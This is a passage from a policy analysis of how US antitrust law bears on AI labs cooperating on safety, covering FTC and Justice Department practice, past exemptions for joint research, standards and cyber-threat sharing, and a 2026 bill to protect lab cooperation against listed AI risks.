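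The FTC raised the same complaint through merger review. In December 2024, Omnicom agreed to buy Interpublic (IPG), a rival advertising company, for about $13 billion. The FTC said the deal would cut the number of large companies that buy advertising space for clients from six to five. It said the remaining companies could then coordinate more easily, including by keeping advertising away from particular publishers.

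The June 2025 settlement let the merger go ahead but bars the new company from steering advertising away from publishers because of their political or ideological views, or agreeing with others to do so. Individual clients can still decide where their own advertisements appear. The settlement does not address the fees clients pay, although five companies could coordinate on fees as easily as on boycotts, so it looks more like a policy about political speech than an ordinary merger remedy. The FTC could reply that lost advertising was the harm it had evidence of. Omnicom wanted the merger, so it had no reason to contest the point in court.

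The FTC could use the same method on an AI lab. If a lab needed approval to buy a startup, the agency could ask it to promise not to join any agreement to delay models, and the lab would probably accept.

| Cooperation | Alleged harm to competition | Outcome in court | What happened to the cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carmakers' deal with California | Rivals agreed on the quality of their cars | No case; the inquiry closed after about five months | Survived |
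| Net-Zero Banking Alliance | Rivals agreed to limit credit to fossil fuel companies | No case against the alliance | Closed in October 2025 |
| Investment managers' climate group | Shared owners pressed coal producers to mine less | Most claims survived in August 2025 | Suspended in January 2025 |
| GARM | Advertisers agreed to boycott platforms | Dismissed in March 2026 | Closed in August 2024 |

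A company may leave a group even if it expects to win in court. Suppose membership is worth $1 million to a bank, mostly in reputation, and the bank sees a 2% chance of a case that would cost $100 million in legal fees and lost business. The expected cost is $2 million, so the bank leaves. The carmakers had more reason to stay, because their deal spared them from building different cars for different states.

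Labs that share warnings about jailbreaks are in a position closer to the carmakers', since each gets useful information that it could not easily produce alone. A coordinated pause would be more fragile because it would cost every member sales. A demand for documents could give a reluctant lab an excuse to leave, and the others would then have little reason to continue.

Targets of an investigation can sometimes challenge it in court. In May 2025 the FTC demanded documents from Media Matters, a liberal media watchdog, about its contacts with advertisers. A federal judge blocked the demand that August, finding that it was probably retaliation for the group's reporting. Labs could make a similar argument if officials investigated them for publishing essays about slowing down AI development. The argument would help them much less if they were investigated for agreeing to hold back models, because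 such an agreement limits what they sell.

### Collusion behind a good cause

Enforcers answer that a cartel can also claim a good cause. Delrahim defended the carmaker inquiry by arguing that popular aims do not excuse collusion. In the 1920s the world's leading light bulb makers agreed that a standard household bulb should last 1,000 hours, and fined members whose bulbs lasted much longer. They said 1,000-hour bulbs gave brighter, more efficient light. This was partly true, because a hotter filament is more efficient and burns out sooner, but customers also had to buy bulbs more often.

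This is a strong argument for investigating agreements that limit output, including a safety pause, but not for choosing targets by their politics. An enforcer worried about collusion could say which customers had paid more or received less, and would also investigate groups whose cause the president liked. The inquiry into the carmakers looks worst by that standard, because it began so soon after Trump's complaints. The coal case looks better, since the states at least named a product and a price.

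### How officials answered the labs

When Amodei called for a slower pace and a waiver in September 2026, the response in Washington was mostly hostile. According to *What you need to know about the AI guardrails debate* (Hallas, 2026), Trump largely dismissed concerns about AI as fearmongering. In *Antitrust and AI's Threat to Humanity*, the antitrust scholar Hovenkamp (2026) attributes the president's position to a fear that restraints would weaken the United States against China.

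The suspicion predated the request. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that the company was frightening people into supporting rules that would hurt smaller competitors.

FTC chair Andrew Ferguson gave the fullest argument on September 15, as reported in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026). He said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. Regulations could keep newcomers out and an exemption could let the established companies stop competing with one another, which together would leave customers with nowhere else to go.

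This is a good argument against a broad exemption combined with expensive rules. It is weaker against a waiver for safety talks only, because the labs would still compete on price and release dates. Ferguson said he was giving his personal opinion and that Trump would set the government's AI policy. Since *Slaughter*, Trump can also fire him for disagreeing.

Two Republican senators, Ted Cruz and Josh Hawley, rejected exemptions the same day, according to a Politico account reposted by Mark (2026) in *Smackdown for AI companies seeking ‘antitrust exemption’*. Cruz called the chief executives' position "just lunacy" and suggested that companies about to destroy the world should stop. Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would let three or four of the most powerful companies in history collude. Republicans were divided, however. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption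 to defense bill*, reports that other senators had tried to add an AI exemption to the annual defense bill.

Two days later, a top US official was more open, saying that enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. The administration's later "moat-digging" remark was harsher, but it concerned a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. An official could oppose that exemption without objecting to joint tests.

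Opposition to the labs also crossed party lines. Hovenkamp notes that Lina Khan, who led the FTC under Biden, appears not to want restraints on AI development because she thinks existing law, the courts and the FTC can deal with dangerous products. He objects that such enforcement comes only after the harm, whereas private standards, such as those for building materials, are meant to prevent it. Hanley and Rao, critics of the big AI companies, want structured safety talks only until "real leadership" arrives in Washington.

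Officials' disagreement with the labs is therefore weak evidence of politicization. But if the White House ordered a case against the labs to keep American AI ahead of China's, that would be politicization even if the labs had broken the law.

The administration had also sent mixed signals before September. A few weeks after Baasch urged enforcers to be wary of intervening in AI, Assefi, then acting head of the Antitrust Division, said he wanted America to be a "giant" in AI but did not want companies "running afoul of information-sharing and collaboration", according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). He was warning about activities that the labs consider the safest, and he didn't specify which kinds of sharing he meant, so a cautious lawyer could apply the warning to almost anything.

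### Cooperation that officials favor

Officials who like an agreement's purpose or members could also tolerate it even if it harms competition. On September 29, two weeks after Ferguson's remarks, Trump and several leading companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments on AI. Its first deadlines followed in December. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

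The Accord does not exempt anything from the antitrust laws, because only Congress can do that, and a Justice Department promise not to sue would bind only the Department. The Supreme Court dealt with a similar situation in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940). In 1935 and 1936, large oil companies bought surplus gasoline in the Midwest to keep prices from falling. Federal officials had encouraged such efforts under a New Deal law that gave approved programs immunity, until the Court struck that law down in May 1935.

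The oil companies argued that officials had known about the buying and approved of it. The Court upheld their convictions and held that officials could not create immunity by tolerating the program, because Congress had specified how companies could obtain immunity. Franklin Roosevelt was president both when officials encouraged the companies and when prosecutors charged them. A company that relied on a clear official statement would have a better defense against criminal charges today, but its customers could still seek treble damages.

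The commitments announced so far carry little antitrust risk because a company that sets up a safety team or pays an auditor can still release whatever it likes. The minimum standards could be riskier, depending on their content. A rule that companies must log what their agents do would leave them competing as before. But if the companies agreed that none would train a larger model until its auditor approved, they would be restricting output, even if the president signed the agreement.

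Chen (2026), in *White House AI Accord Raises Monopoly Fears*, describes a different worry among smaller companies, that the largest labs will write safety rules whose costs they can absorb and their competitors can't. Chen also reports that a bipartisan group of 26 state attorneys general urged Congress to legislate on AI safety without shielding the leading companies from competition. These attorneys general can bring antitrust cases themselves, so their letter suggests that some states would not defer to the federal government if the Accord began to exclude rivals.

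According to *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026), by July 2026 the White House was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A lab that obeys a lawful order to hold back a model has not made an agreement with its rivals. If officials instead ask several labs to hold back models and the labs settle the details among themselves, the arrangement looks more like the oil companies' program.

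Such tolerance gives officials leverage. Suppose the Justice Department privately tells five labs it has no objection to a shared limit on training. One of them then criticizes the administration, and the department opens an inquiry into that lab alone. The lab would have no public document to rely on, and its agreement with the others would be evidence against it. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic gives labs some reason to take this risk seriously, although Anthropic's place among the six companies shows that a lab can fight one part of the government and work with another.

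### How likely is a federal case?

A federal lawsuit over shared jailbreak reports or joint tests is very unlikely in the next few years, because the evidence of harm would be thin and the White House is asking competing labs to meet common standards. A lawsuit over a signed pause without government backing is realistic, though probably less likely than not. The legal theory would be strong, and the president dislikes the idea of slowing down. But to sue, the government would have to argue in public that labs had tested dangerous models for too long, and it could press them to end the agreement instead.

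An investigation is more likely than a lawsuit in either situation, because officials can demand documents without first persuading a judge that anyone has broken the law. The carmaker inquiry lasted about five months, longer than the 90-day halt described earlier. An inquiry might not cut short a halt of that length, but it could discourage the labs from agreeing to another. Officials would also collect internal messages that subscribers could seek for their own suits, as the plaintiffs in *Buist* will try to do.

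Legal uncertainty may deter more cooperation than either. In November 2026, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) included a continuing debate over whether existing law could handle an agreed slowdown or whether labs needed special protection. The agencies had published nothing to replace the guidelines they withdrew in 2024. Officials who wanted to discourage cooperation would not need to act, because a lab's lawyers already have reasons to advise against it.

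A change of administration adds a risk that no current official can remove. The five-year limit for criminal charges starts with the last act under an agreement. If labs signed a pause agreement in January 2027, the limit would run until at least January 2032, and longer if the agreement continued. A new president will take office in January 2029, with about three years of that period left. There is also no fixed time limit on the government asking a court to end an agreement.

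The Net-Zero Banking Alliance began with encouragement from one administration, and its largest American members left less than four years later, as another took office. The labs could not count on a Democratic successor either, given Khan's views. Officials who now favor the Accord may also change their minds, as Roosevelt's officials did about the oil companies.

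## What have past antitrust exemptions for standards and joint research achieved?

Companies often want written legal protection because officials who tolerate an agreement can change their minds. Congress has protected joint research since 1984, standards bodies since 2004 and the sharing of cyber threat information since 2015, and the government has offered other protection in emergencies. Congress wrote none of these laws for AI labs, but their record is the best available evidence on whether legal protection increases cooperation and whether companies abuse it.

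### Joint research

In the early 1980s, many members of Congress thought that fear of antitrust suits kept American companies from sharing the cost of research while foreign rivals caught up. According to a 1983 House report, the American share of the world's technology had fallen from about 75% to about 50% in a decade (Link, Paton and Siegel, 2001, *An Econometric Analysis of Trends in Research Joint Venture Activity*). Congress passed the National Cooperative Research Act in 1984. In 1993 it extended the act to joint production and renamed it the National Cooperative Research and Production Act.

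The act is not a full exemption, because a joint venture that unreasonably harms competition is still illegal. Instead, it guarantees that courts will judge covered ventures under the rule of reason, and it lowers the damages for ventures that notify the government. The guarantee is automatic, but the lower damages require a filing, as the Department of Justice's *Filing a Notification Under the NCRPA* explains:

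1. The companies sign a written agreement to work together.
2. Within 90 days, they send the Justice Department and the FTC a list of members and a description of the venture's aims.
3. The department publishes a short notice naming the members and the area of work.
4. The companies report any later change in membership or aims within 90 days.

If customers then sue and prove a loss of $10 million, they recover $10 million instead of $30 million. They also get their legal fees and usually interest from the date the harm began. The limit also applies to state antitrust claims. The government does not approve the venture and can still sue to stop it.

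The U.S. *National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993* does not protect agreements to divide up a market or to limit what a venture's members produce outside it. It also does not protect exchanges of information about prices, costs or marketing unless the project reasonably needs them, or restrictions on members' other research except where reasonably necessary to protect confidential information. Two labs could therefore get protection for building a tool to monitor models, but a coordinated pause would fall outside the act, because the purpose of a pause is to limit what each lab does on its own.

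The act suits planned projects better than urgent warnings. Its rule-of-reason guarantee covers companies that are making or carrying out a contract. Felstead thinks many forms of joint safety research could qualify. But Just Security points out that AI researchers often need to work together too quickly for a formal contract, so they would usually have nothing to file.

### Who used the research law

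American companies formed 575 research ventures between 1985 and 1994, or nearly 58 a year, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Collaborative R&D*. Most worked on improving production processes. Filings peaked in 1995 and then fell steeply. The Department of Justice's *Antitrust Division Workload Statistics FY 2015–2024* list 152 new filings in ten years, falling from 32 in 2015 to 15 in 2024. The department then stopped publishing these figures, according to its *Division Operations* page, so there is no official count for the period in which OpenAI and Anthropic began testing each other's models.

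Link and colleagues tried to explain the rise and fall in filings using monthly data from 1985 to 1998. Companies filed more often when American high-technology firms were doing badly against foreign rivals, and less often when mergers were common. The researchers also looked for a lasting change after three events: Bill Clinton's election, the 1993 extension of the act, and the start of the Advanced Technology Program, a Commerce Department program that funded joint research. The results suggested that the change came with the funding program. Its budget fell from $512 million in 1995 to $212 million in 1998, which may help explain why filings fell too.

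Funding therefore seems to have mattered more than the 1993 extension of legal protection. Part of the effect was automatic, because a joint venture had to file under the 1984 act before the program released any funds to it, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Registration* (1998). Some of the companies counted may have cared little about antitrust law.

Researchers also can't see ventures that never filed, and because the act covered every industry at once, they have no unprotected American companies to compare with the protected ones. There is good evidence that companies used the law, but little evidence that it led to research that would not have happened otherwise.

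### Did research partners collude?

Companies that do research together may find it easier to collude on prices. Duso, Röller and Seldeslachts (2010), in *Collusion through Joint R&D*, looked for signs of this in 785 ventures that companies filed between 1985 and 1999. They reasoned that partners who use joint research to cut costs will sell more and take customers from outsiders, while partners who collude will sell less to raise prices, losing some sales to outsiders. They therefore treated a fall in the partners' market share as a sign of collusion.

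On average, joining a venture made no clear difference to market share. But companies gained share when their partners were not competitors, and lost it when their ventures connected them with about 18% or more of their direct competitors. Large companies often belonged to several ventures, so they could pass this level even if no single venture did. In 1999 Chevron's largest venture included five of its 31 competitors (16%), but all its ventures together included nine (29%).

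The leading AI labs would be far above 18%, since the Frontier Model Forum includes most of them. But the figure is only a rough warning, because the typical industry in the study had about 34 companies and frontier AI has only a handful. Market share can also fall for innocent reasons, such as partners leaving the work to one another. The researchers found no sign of that in ventures among non-competitors, where larger networks brought larger gains.

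In *Do Research Joint Ventures Serve a Collusive Function?*, the economist Michelle Sovinsky used a change in criminal enforcement to test whether companies use research ventures to collude. In 1993 the Justice Department promised automatic amnesty to the first company that reported a cartel before an investigation began. This made collusion riskier, because any member could now turn the others in, but it didn't make honest research less useful. After the change, the average chance that a company would join a research venture fell by 41% among computer and chip makers, 34% among telecommunications firms and 33% among oil refiners. The policy should not have had this effect if companies joined ventures only for research.

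The evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. Sovinsky controlled for factors such as company size and research spending, but soon after the new policy arrived, the government cut research funding and American high-technology firms recovered. Link and colleagues attributed the decline to those two changes. Sovinsky also describes price-fixers that had been research partners, including four memory chip makers that paid more than $732 million in fines. These cases show that the same companies can cooperate on research and fix prices, but not that they used the research to fix prices.

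Research partners can also harm the companies they leave out. In *Strategic Choice of Partners*, Röller, Siebert and Tombak found evidence in the same filings that companies used joint ventures to exclude rivals and gain market power. Labs that admitted only the largest developers to a safety project would invite suspicion of doing the same, even if they never discussed prices.

### How companies captured safety standards

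*American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982) concerned a device that shuts off a boiler's fuel before the boiler runs dry and explodes. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for decades. In 1971 a small rival, Hydrolevel, won an important customer with a version that waited briefly before cutting the fuel.

The engineering society's boiler code was law in 46 states, and a McDonnell & Miller executive was vice chairman of the subcommittee that interpreted the relevant part. He and his colleagues met the subcommittee's chairman and planned a letter asking the society about devices with a time delay. The society's staff passed the letter to the chairman, who drafted a reply suggesting that such devices were unsafe. The society sent the reply on its own letterhead, and McDonnell & Miller's sales staff used it to discourage customers from buying from Hydrolevel.

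The Supreme Court held the society liable, six to three, although the society had gained nothing from the scheme. The society had given its volunteers the authority they misused, and the Court reasoned that liability would push the society to prevent further misuse.

In *Allied Tube*, an expert panel of a fire-safety association had approved plastic tubing, but members could still reject it at the annual meeting. Makers of steel tubing paid for recruits to join the association and attend, told them where to sit, and directed their votes with walkie-talkies and hand signals. The members rejected plastic tubing by 394 votes to 390. The jury found that Allied Tube had broken none of the association's rules and had acted partly because it genuinely believed plastic was unsafe, but still held the company liable for $3.8 million in lost profits, trebled to $11.4 million.

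In that verdict, sincere concern about safety did not excuse an unfair process. A lab that honestly believes open-weight models are dangerous could therefore still break the law by packing the committee that decides whether customers may use them.

Standards bodies tightened their procedures after such cases. The engineering society began publishing its interpretations, had several people review each one, and asked volunteers to declare conflicts of interest. The fire-safety association now requires 180 days of membership before people can vote on its codes at the annual meeting. Federal policy defines a proper standards process by openness, a balance of interests, due process, appeals and consensus.

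### Why the 2004 law leaves out the companies

After *Hydrolevel*, standards bodies had reason to fear ruinous damages for the actions of volunteers they barely supervised. Congress responded with the Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004, which extended the research law to bodies whose procedures have those five features. The 2004 act did not give the same relief to the companies whose employees write the standards.

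| | Members of a joint research venture | Standards body | Companies that help write a standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the act guarantee the rule of reason? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Can a filing limit them to actual damages? | Yes | Yes | No |
| What must the filing disclose? | The members and the venture's aims | The body's name and its activities | Companies cannot file in this role |

Congress's definition of a standards body excludes "the parties participating" in it. Congress also kept full liability for anyone who takes a direct part in an illegal standards activity, is not a full-time employee of the body, and works in a business likely to benefit. Under these rules, the engineering society in *Hydrolevel* could have limited its damages, but McDonnell & Miller could not have. Courts would probably still judge most standards under the rule of reason, but participating companies would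 rely on ordinary case law for that treatment and would face treble damages if they lost.

Standards bodies use the law. In February 2025, ASTM International, which writes technical standards for many industries, filed an updated list of its work, according to the Department of Justice's *Notice Pursuant to the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993* (2025). But there is little evidence on whether the law led to more or better standards. Large bodies such as ASTM were writing standards long before 2004, and the companies that supply most of the experts gained little from it.

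An independent body that wrote AI safety tests could probably qualify if it gave small developers and customers a real say. The Frontier Model Forum probably could not in its present form, because its members are all large developers. In either case, labs that used a test to shut out a competitor would face the same damages as before.

### The IEEE letters

Standards can also cause disputes over patents. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) writes the standard behind Wi-Fi, which uses thousands of patented inventions. Once manufacturers have built the standard into their products, a patent owner can threaten to block sales unless the manufacturers pay high royalties. IEEE therefore asks patent owners to promise to license their patents on reasonable terms.

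In 2015 IEEE planned to make that promise stricter. Patent owners who gave it would generally have to wait for a court ruling and a first appeal before they could block a product. IEEE also recommended basing royalties on the smallest component that uses the invention, such as a chip, instead of the whole device. It asked the Justice Department for a business review letter, and that February the department replied that it did not intend to challenge the policy, which it thought could help competition.

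In September 2020, under a new president, Delrahim sent IEEE a new, unsolicited letter. He wrote that people had wrongly treated the 2015 letter as an endorsement, that the policy could discourage inventors, and that IEEE should consider changing it. In April 2021, after another change of president, the department reclassified Delrahim's letter from a business review to advocacy. IEEE still relaxed its policy in 2022.

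The reversal looks like a change of policy rather than a favor to one company, because Delrahim had argued publicly since 2017 that antitrust enforcers were too hard on patent owners. It was still a problem for anyone relying on the 2015 letter, which was reversed even though IEEE's policy had not changed. A lab with a letter approving joint tests would face the same risk after the next election.

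Companies seldom ask for such letters now. They made 49 requests in 1995 (Department of Justice, *Antitrust Division Workload Statistics FY 1990–1999*), but no more than nine in any year from 2005 to 2014 (Department of Justice, *Antitrust Division Workload Statistics FY 2005–2014*). From 2021 to 2024 they made three in total.

### Sharing cyber threats

Guidance also had limited effect in cybersecurity. In 2000 the Justice Department told an electricity research group that it would not challenge a plan to share information about cyber threats. In 2014 the agencies found that lawyers were still warning companies against such sharing, and issued their joint statement. Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act 20 months later, in December 2015.

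The act exempts companies from federal antitrust law when they exchange information about cyber threats, or help one another deal with them, for cybersecurity purposes. They need no contract, filing or approval. The exemption does not cover price-fixing, dividing markets, boycotts, or exchanging customer lists or future competitive plans. In July 2026, senators and representatives from both parties introduced a bill that would take a similar approach to AI security risks.

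Congress let the act lapse on October 1, 2025, revived it in November, and later extended it to September 30, 2026. A lab that wants to rely on it after that date would need to check whether Congress has renewed it again. Information that companies shared while the act was in force remains protected.

The evidence that the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 increased sharing is weak. Banks had already set up a group to share information about threats in 1999. The best-known figures come from a system through which companies and the Department of Homeland Security exchange threat data automatically. In 2024 the department's inspector general reported that the amount of data shared through it had fallen by more than 90% between 2020 and 2022, partly because one large federal contributor had stopped taking part. These figures don't measure what companies tell one another directly,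 which is what the antitrust protection mainly affects. Researchers could learn more by comparing private sharing before, during and after the act's lapse in 2025.

Just Security argues that the act made the legal boundary far clearer, though it may not have moved it much. That is plausible, and it would help explain why the act has left so little trace in public records, since nobody counts the calls that lawyers would once have blocked. The lack of records also means that supporters have little evidence that the act worked.

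### Agreements in emergencies

The Defense Production Act of 1950 goes further than the research law because it can protect an agreement to divide up work or supplies. Section 708 lets the government sponsor a voluntary agreement among companies to meet a national defense need. The attorney general must find that no approach less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose. Officials attend the meetings and keep records, and an agreement expires after five years unless the government renews it. Companies that follow the agreement have a defense against federal and state antitrust claims, including criminal charges.

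These agreements have produced substantial cooperation. After Egypt took over the Suez Canal in 1956, the Eisenhower administration let a committee of American oil companies plan how to supply Europe. When the canal closed that autumn, the companies rearranged tanker routes and replaced much of the missing oil. Shipping companies also have a standing agreement with the Pentagon to provide ships in a crisis. In return, they get priority in carrying the Pentagon's peacetime cargo, so antitrust protection is not their only reason to join.

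The oil case also shows why the protection needs limits, because companies that meet to handle an emergency can use the meetings to discuss prices. Oil prices in the United States rose in early 1957, and the next year the government charged 29 companies with conspiring to raise them. A judge acquitted them all in 1960.

During the 2020 pandemic, the government used quick letters and a voluntary agreement to let companies cooperate. In March the Justice Department and the FTC promised to answer questions about pandemic projects within a week of receiving the information they needed. On April 4 the department cleared a plan by medical distributors to work with the government on supplying masks and other protective equipment. In May it cleared hog farmers to share advice on killing hogs that closed slaughterhouses could not take. In July it let six drugmakers discuss factory capacity and materials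 for antibody treatments, but not prices. The voluntary agreement, which covered medical supplies, took effect only in August, five months after Trump declared a national emergency.

The faster reviews seem to have attracted some companies. The department received eight requests for business reviews in fiscal 2020, compared with five the year before and one the year after. But not all eight concerned the pandemic, and eight is a small number for a national emergency. Many companies probably went ahead without asking. No study appears to have measured how many additional masks or treatments resulted from the letters or the voluntary agreement.

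### What made protection useful, and what invited abuse

Companies cooperated most when they had a reason beyond legal protection, such as research grants, defense cargo or a crisis. The protection probably made cooperation easier, but it seldom seems to have been the main cause.

Protection was most useful when it covered private lawsuits and companies could tell in advance whether they qualified. The research law and the cybersecurity act both list forbidden subjects, such as unrelated price information, so an engineer can learn the limits without waiting for a legal opinion. But companies can rely less on a statute with an expiry date, as they found when the cybersecurity act lapsed.

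Abuse was easiest when a few people with a stake in the outcome controlled it, as in *Hydrolevel*, where one chairman could answer on behalf of a whole society. Open membership did not prevent abuse in *Allied Tube*, where anyone could pay to join the association. Balanced voting, published decisions and a right of appeal address the problem more directly. The 2004 law helps deter abuse by keeping companies fully liable for misusing a standard, but it also gives them less reason to take part.

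Close government supervision offers the strongest protection against hidden collusion, but in 2020 it took months to arrange. That would be too slow for a lab that needs to warn others about a jailbreak today, and such a warning carries little risk of collusion. An agreement among labs to pause AI development for a long time could harm competition much more, so the delay and the supervision would be easier to justify.

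## What legal protection could AI labs get?

Labs that want more certainty than case law provides could ask for anything from official guidance on existing law to a statute that requires the safety measure itself. The antitrust agencies could publish guidance quickly because they would not need Congress.

### Guidance from the agencies

From 2000 until December 2024, the Justice Department and the FTC had joint guidelines on collaboration between competitors. These included "safety zones" for projects that the agencies would not normally challenge. One covered companies that together had no more than 20% of any market the project affected. Another covered joint research if at least three independent rivals could do comparable work. Neither applied to agreements that were illegal per se.

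The safety zones would have given the leading labs limited help. Together the labs have far more than 20% of the market for chatbot subscriptions. If there were only five frontier labs, two of them could have used the research zone for a joint project, because three rivals would remain, but three labs could not have. A coordinated pause would probably have fallen outside both zones. The withdrawal therefore removed some reassurance about small projects, but the labs lost no permission for large ones.

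The FTC's three Democratic commissioners outvoted its two Republicans to withdraw the guidelines in the last weeks of the Biden administration. According to Felstead, the majority thought the guidelines relied on outdated policy statements and had not kept up with the law. Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, dissented. His later suspicion of an AI exemption is consistent with that vote, because an exemption would change the law rather than explain it as guidelines do.

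In February 2026 the two agencies opened a public inquiry into new guidelines. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, welcomed the inquiry and specifically asked for guidance on AI safety and security. RAND, the Council on Strategic Risks and several others made similar requests, according to Just Security. The Mercatus Center, a research center at George Mason University, wanted more certainty about standards and safety testing, and also about joint research and shared infrastructure for data centers.

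a16z (2026), a venture capital firm, asked for safe harbors covering AI evaluations, open standards and the sharing of information about misuse. It wanted exchanges of future plans for prices, output or innovation to remain "highly suspect". Guidelines written this way would cover the three lower rungs of cooperation but not agreed delays or pauses. The firm has an interest in that outcome, since the startups it backs could use shared tests and might suffer from a pact among the largest labs. But the distinction is also close to the one the Second Circuit drew in *Todd*.

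The International Center for Law & Economics argued that legal uncertainty does most of its harm by deterring collaborations. This is plausible, but the center's AI example comes from one of Felstead's articles, so it adds no new evidence of how often labs abandon safety projects.

By mid-November 2026, nine months after the inquiry opened, the agencies had issued no new guidelines. They could address AI before finishing general guidelines by issuing a short separate statement on jailbreak reports and joint tests, as they did for cyber threats in 2014. The Trump administration gave them a reason to do so in April, when it promised to help companies coordinate against distillation.

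Agency guidance does not bind private plaintiffs, state attorneys general or judges, and new officials can withdraw it. It would help most with the least legally risky forms of cooperation, where lawyers' caution may be a bigger obstacle than the law.

### What the July 2026 bill would protect

A statute could bind plaintiffs as well as the agencies. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, which Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced on July 23, 2026, would exempt cooperation against six kinds of risk. It covers the potential for AI to:

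1. threaten US national security in the hands of China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, for example after one of them steals or distills it
2. substantially help someone make or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon
3. disrupt critical infrastructure badly enough to affect security, public health or safety
4. substantially weaken people's ability to monitor, control or shut down the AI
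5. improve itself or other AI in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of these harms
6. be vulnerable to unauthorized access that creates such a risk or benefits one of the four countries

These dangers are behind most proposals to slow down, but the list leaves out much of what labs test for. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they looked partly at flattery and made-up answers, neither of which is listed. Ordinary antitrust law would still apply to tests like those.

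Labs could share information about a covered risk, or help one another deal with it by lending staff or hardware, without asking permission or filing anything. This protection would not cover price-fixing, dividing markets, boycotts or exchanges of price and cost information.

Labs could also agree to delay or limit the release, training or development of AI. Before starting, they would have to send the head of the Antitrust Division a written notice describing the specific risk and the scope of the restriction. They would not need the department's approval, and the bill sets no waiting period, maximum duration or limit on how many labs may join. The notice would stay secret, and the department could use it only in deciding whether to seek a court order.

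The exemption would therefore let labs do many things, but only for a narrow purpose. Even a halt to all frontier training could qualify if the labs tied it to a listed risk, such as AI that improves itself. In *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026), the sponsors present the bill as a defense against Chinese espionage and do not mention delays. Many of the supporters they quote may mainly want legal protection for sharing information.

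The bill might also let labs act together against distillation. The information-sharing protection excludes boycotts, and an agreement to cut off the same suspicious accounts could count as one. But cutting off accounts limits the use of AI, so labs that notified the department first could probably rely on the rule for delays and limits.

### How labs could lose the protection

The exemption would be an affirmative defense, so the labs would have to prove they qualified. They would need to show that they probably acted in good faith, and that no more than an "insubstantial part" of their conduct had another purpose. A lab that received information from a rival would also need reasonable internal controls to stop its staff from using the information for other purposes, such as planning products.

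Judges can seldom accept a defense like this at the start of a case, because it depends on evidence. Subscribers who sued over a delay could therefore still reach discovery and read the labs' internal messages. If the defense later succeeded, it would defeat private claims entirely. It would also defeat many state claims, because the bill uses the 2015 cybersecurity act's definition of antitrust law, which includes state antitrust laws that are consistent with federal law. The bill would probably not help the defendants in *Buist*, because it does not mention past agreements and requires notice before a delay begins.

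The Justice Department could ask a judge to stop any cooperation that violated the antitrust laws. The exemption would protect the labs from such an order only if they proved their good faith and purpose. Even then, the department could overcome it by showing that the labs' actions would probably increase the covered risks overall. An administration worried about China could argue that a pause would help Chinese developers catch up and build AI that threatened national security. But it would have to persuade a judge, and even if it succeeded, the labs would apparently owe no damages.

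### The attempt to use the defense bill

Earlier versions of the proposal gave officials more power. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), which Representative Bob Latta offered in June, would have added an exemption to the annual defense bill. Labs would have had to notify the attorney general and the FTC of a delay, and either could have removed the exemption by determining that the labs were acting in bad faith or unreasonably harming competition. A similar amendment that Schiff and Banks filed on July 13 (Congressional Record, 2026) gave this power to the attorney general alone.

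Under either amendment, a lab that followed every rule could have lost its protection, even against private plaintiffs, if an official decided it was acting in bad faith. The bill that Schiff and Banks introduced ten days later requires the department to make its case in court instead. This change removes the most obvious way for officials to punish a lab they dislike.

Lawmakers often try to attach other proposals to the defense bill because Congress passes one every year. In September, Gold reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the legislation earlier in 2026. But the headline said they had "sought" to add one, which suggests that the exemption had since been dropped. The Senate never voted down the July amendment, and it is unclear whether the final bill will contain an exemption.

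The separate bill also faces obstacles. The Senate version went to the Judiciary Committee, according to PolicySoup's tracking page *S. 5105 (119th)* (2026). Ted Cruz and Josh Hawley, the Republicans who publicly rejected an AI exemption in September, sit on that committee. The House version has broader backing, with five Republican and four Democratic cosponsors, according to AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026).

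### Six options compared

The rungs in the table are sharing safety findings (1), testing each other's models (2), setting common standards (3), agreeing on delays (4) and coordinating a pause (5).

| Option | Rungs covered | Protection from private and state suits | Speed | Exposure to political favor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency guidance | 1 to 3 | None, though a judge may find it persuasive | Weeks for a short statement, longer for full guidelines | Medium: it applies to everyone, but new officials can withdraw it |
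| Business review letter | 1 to 3, and perhaps a short delay within a joint project | None | Usually months | High: officials judge one plan at a time and can change their minds |
| Joint-venture filing | 1 and 2 for planned research, 3 for qualifying standards bodies | Partial: actual damages instead of treble | Fast once the companies sign a contract | Low: nobody has to approve it |
| Narrow exemption (the July 2026 bill) | 1, 2, 4 and 5 for the six risks, and parts of 3 | Strong if the labs prove their purpose | Immediate for warnings and fast for delays, once Congress passes it | Medium: the department can sue but must persuade a judge |
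| Supervised voluntary agreement | Potentially all | Strong while the companies follow the agreement | Months, judging by 2020 | High: the government must sponsor it and the attorney general must approve it |
| Law ordering the measure | Whichever the law requires | Very strong | Slow to pass | Low if the law sets the rules, higher if officials choose who must comply |

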